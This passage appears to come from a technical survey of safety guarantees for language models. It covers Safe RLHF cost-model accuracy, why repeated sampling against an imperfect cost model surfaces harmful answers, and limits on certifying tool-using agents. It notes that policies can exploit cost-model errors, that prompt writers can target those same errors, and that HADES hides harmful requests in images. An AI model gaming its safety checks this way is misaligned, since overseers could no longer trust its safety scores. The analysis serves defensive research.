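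In Safe RLHF, the cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly labeled 85.83 percent of test responses as harmful or harmless. The labels were uncertain, since crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.53 percent of the time. Average accuracy is also weak evidence of how accurate the model is on the responses that a search selects.

Suppose that every answer the language model gives to some prompt is harmful, and that the cost model wrongly accepts each one with probability 0.1. If these errors are independent, a search that keeps sampling until the cost model accepts an answer will return a harmful one within 44 attempts with probability 99 percent. More search makes a response within budget more likely here only because it gives the cost model more chances to make an error. The algorithm therefore needs to be able to return a fixed refusal when it finds nothing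 acceptable early on.

Training against a cost model also gives the policy an incentive to exploit the model's errors, since it can lower its cost score that way as well as by becoming safer. Someone who writes prompts to defeat the safeguards can look for the same errors. Ji and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. To estimate the real failure probability, a tester needs new prompts and responses labeled by people, or at least by an independent judge. The tester can then use the binomial test from the certification of robots.

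### Agents that use tools

Safe RLHF covers only single exchanges. Even with a good cost model, agents that browse the web, run code or send messages lack much of what a safety guarantee requires.

Language model agents have no transition model for most of their actions. After a command, the next state depends on a program, a website or another person, and nobody knows the probability of each possible reply. Without these probabilities, a designer can't check a certificate or calculate the lowest achievable failure probability, which a shield needs. Sampling helps little when almost every web page is new to the agent and an attacker may have written it. Even if a learned model of the replies were within 0.001 of the truth at every call, its estimate of the safety probability over 200 calls could be off by about 0.2.

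The unsafe set is also incomplete. Deleting a folder is harmless if a backup exists and may be disastrous if it doesn't, but the agent and the cost model can read identical text in both cases. A designer can list forbidden actions, such as sending a password to an outside address, but the guarantee then covers only those actions.

Testing requires no transition model, but the test tasks have to be representative of those the agent will meet. If the tests omit 1 percent of real tasks and the agent always fails on those, its failure probability can be one percentage point higher than the tests indicate. Such differences matter even for models without tools. Han's model gave harmful answers 12.8 percent of the time on HADES, an unseen set of attacks that hide the harmful request in an image, although training had used a budget of 10 percent.

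*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out that a limit on expected cost doesn't directly express whether an agent keeps to its budget on each request. Software can enforce a strict budget for each request if it can count the cost and block the action. If a payment tool refuses any transaction that would bring the total above $100, the agent can't spend more than that through the tool, whatever it reads or writes. This guarantee doesn't require a learned cost model or probabilities for the replies, but it limits only how much the agent spends, not what it buys.
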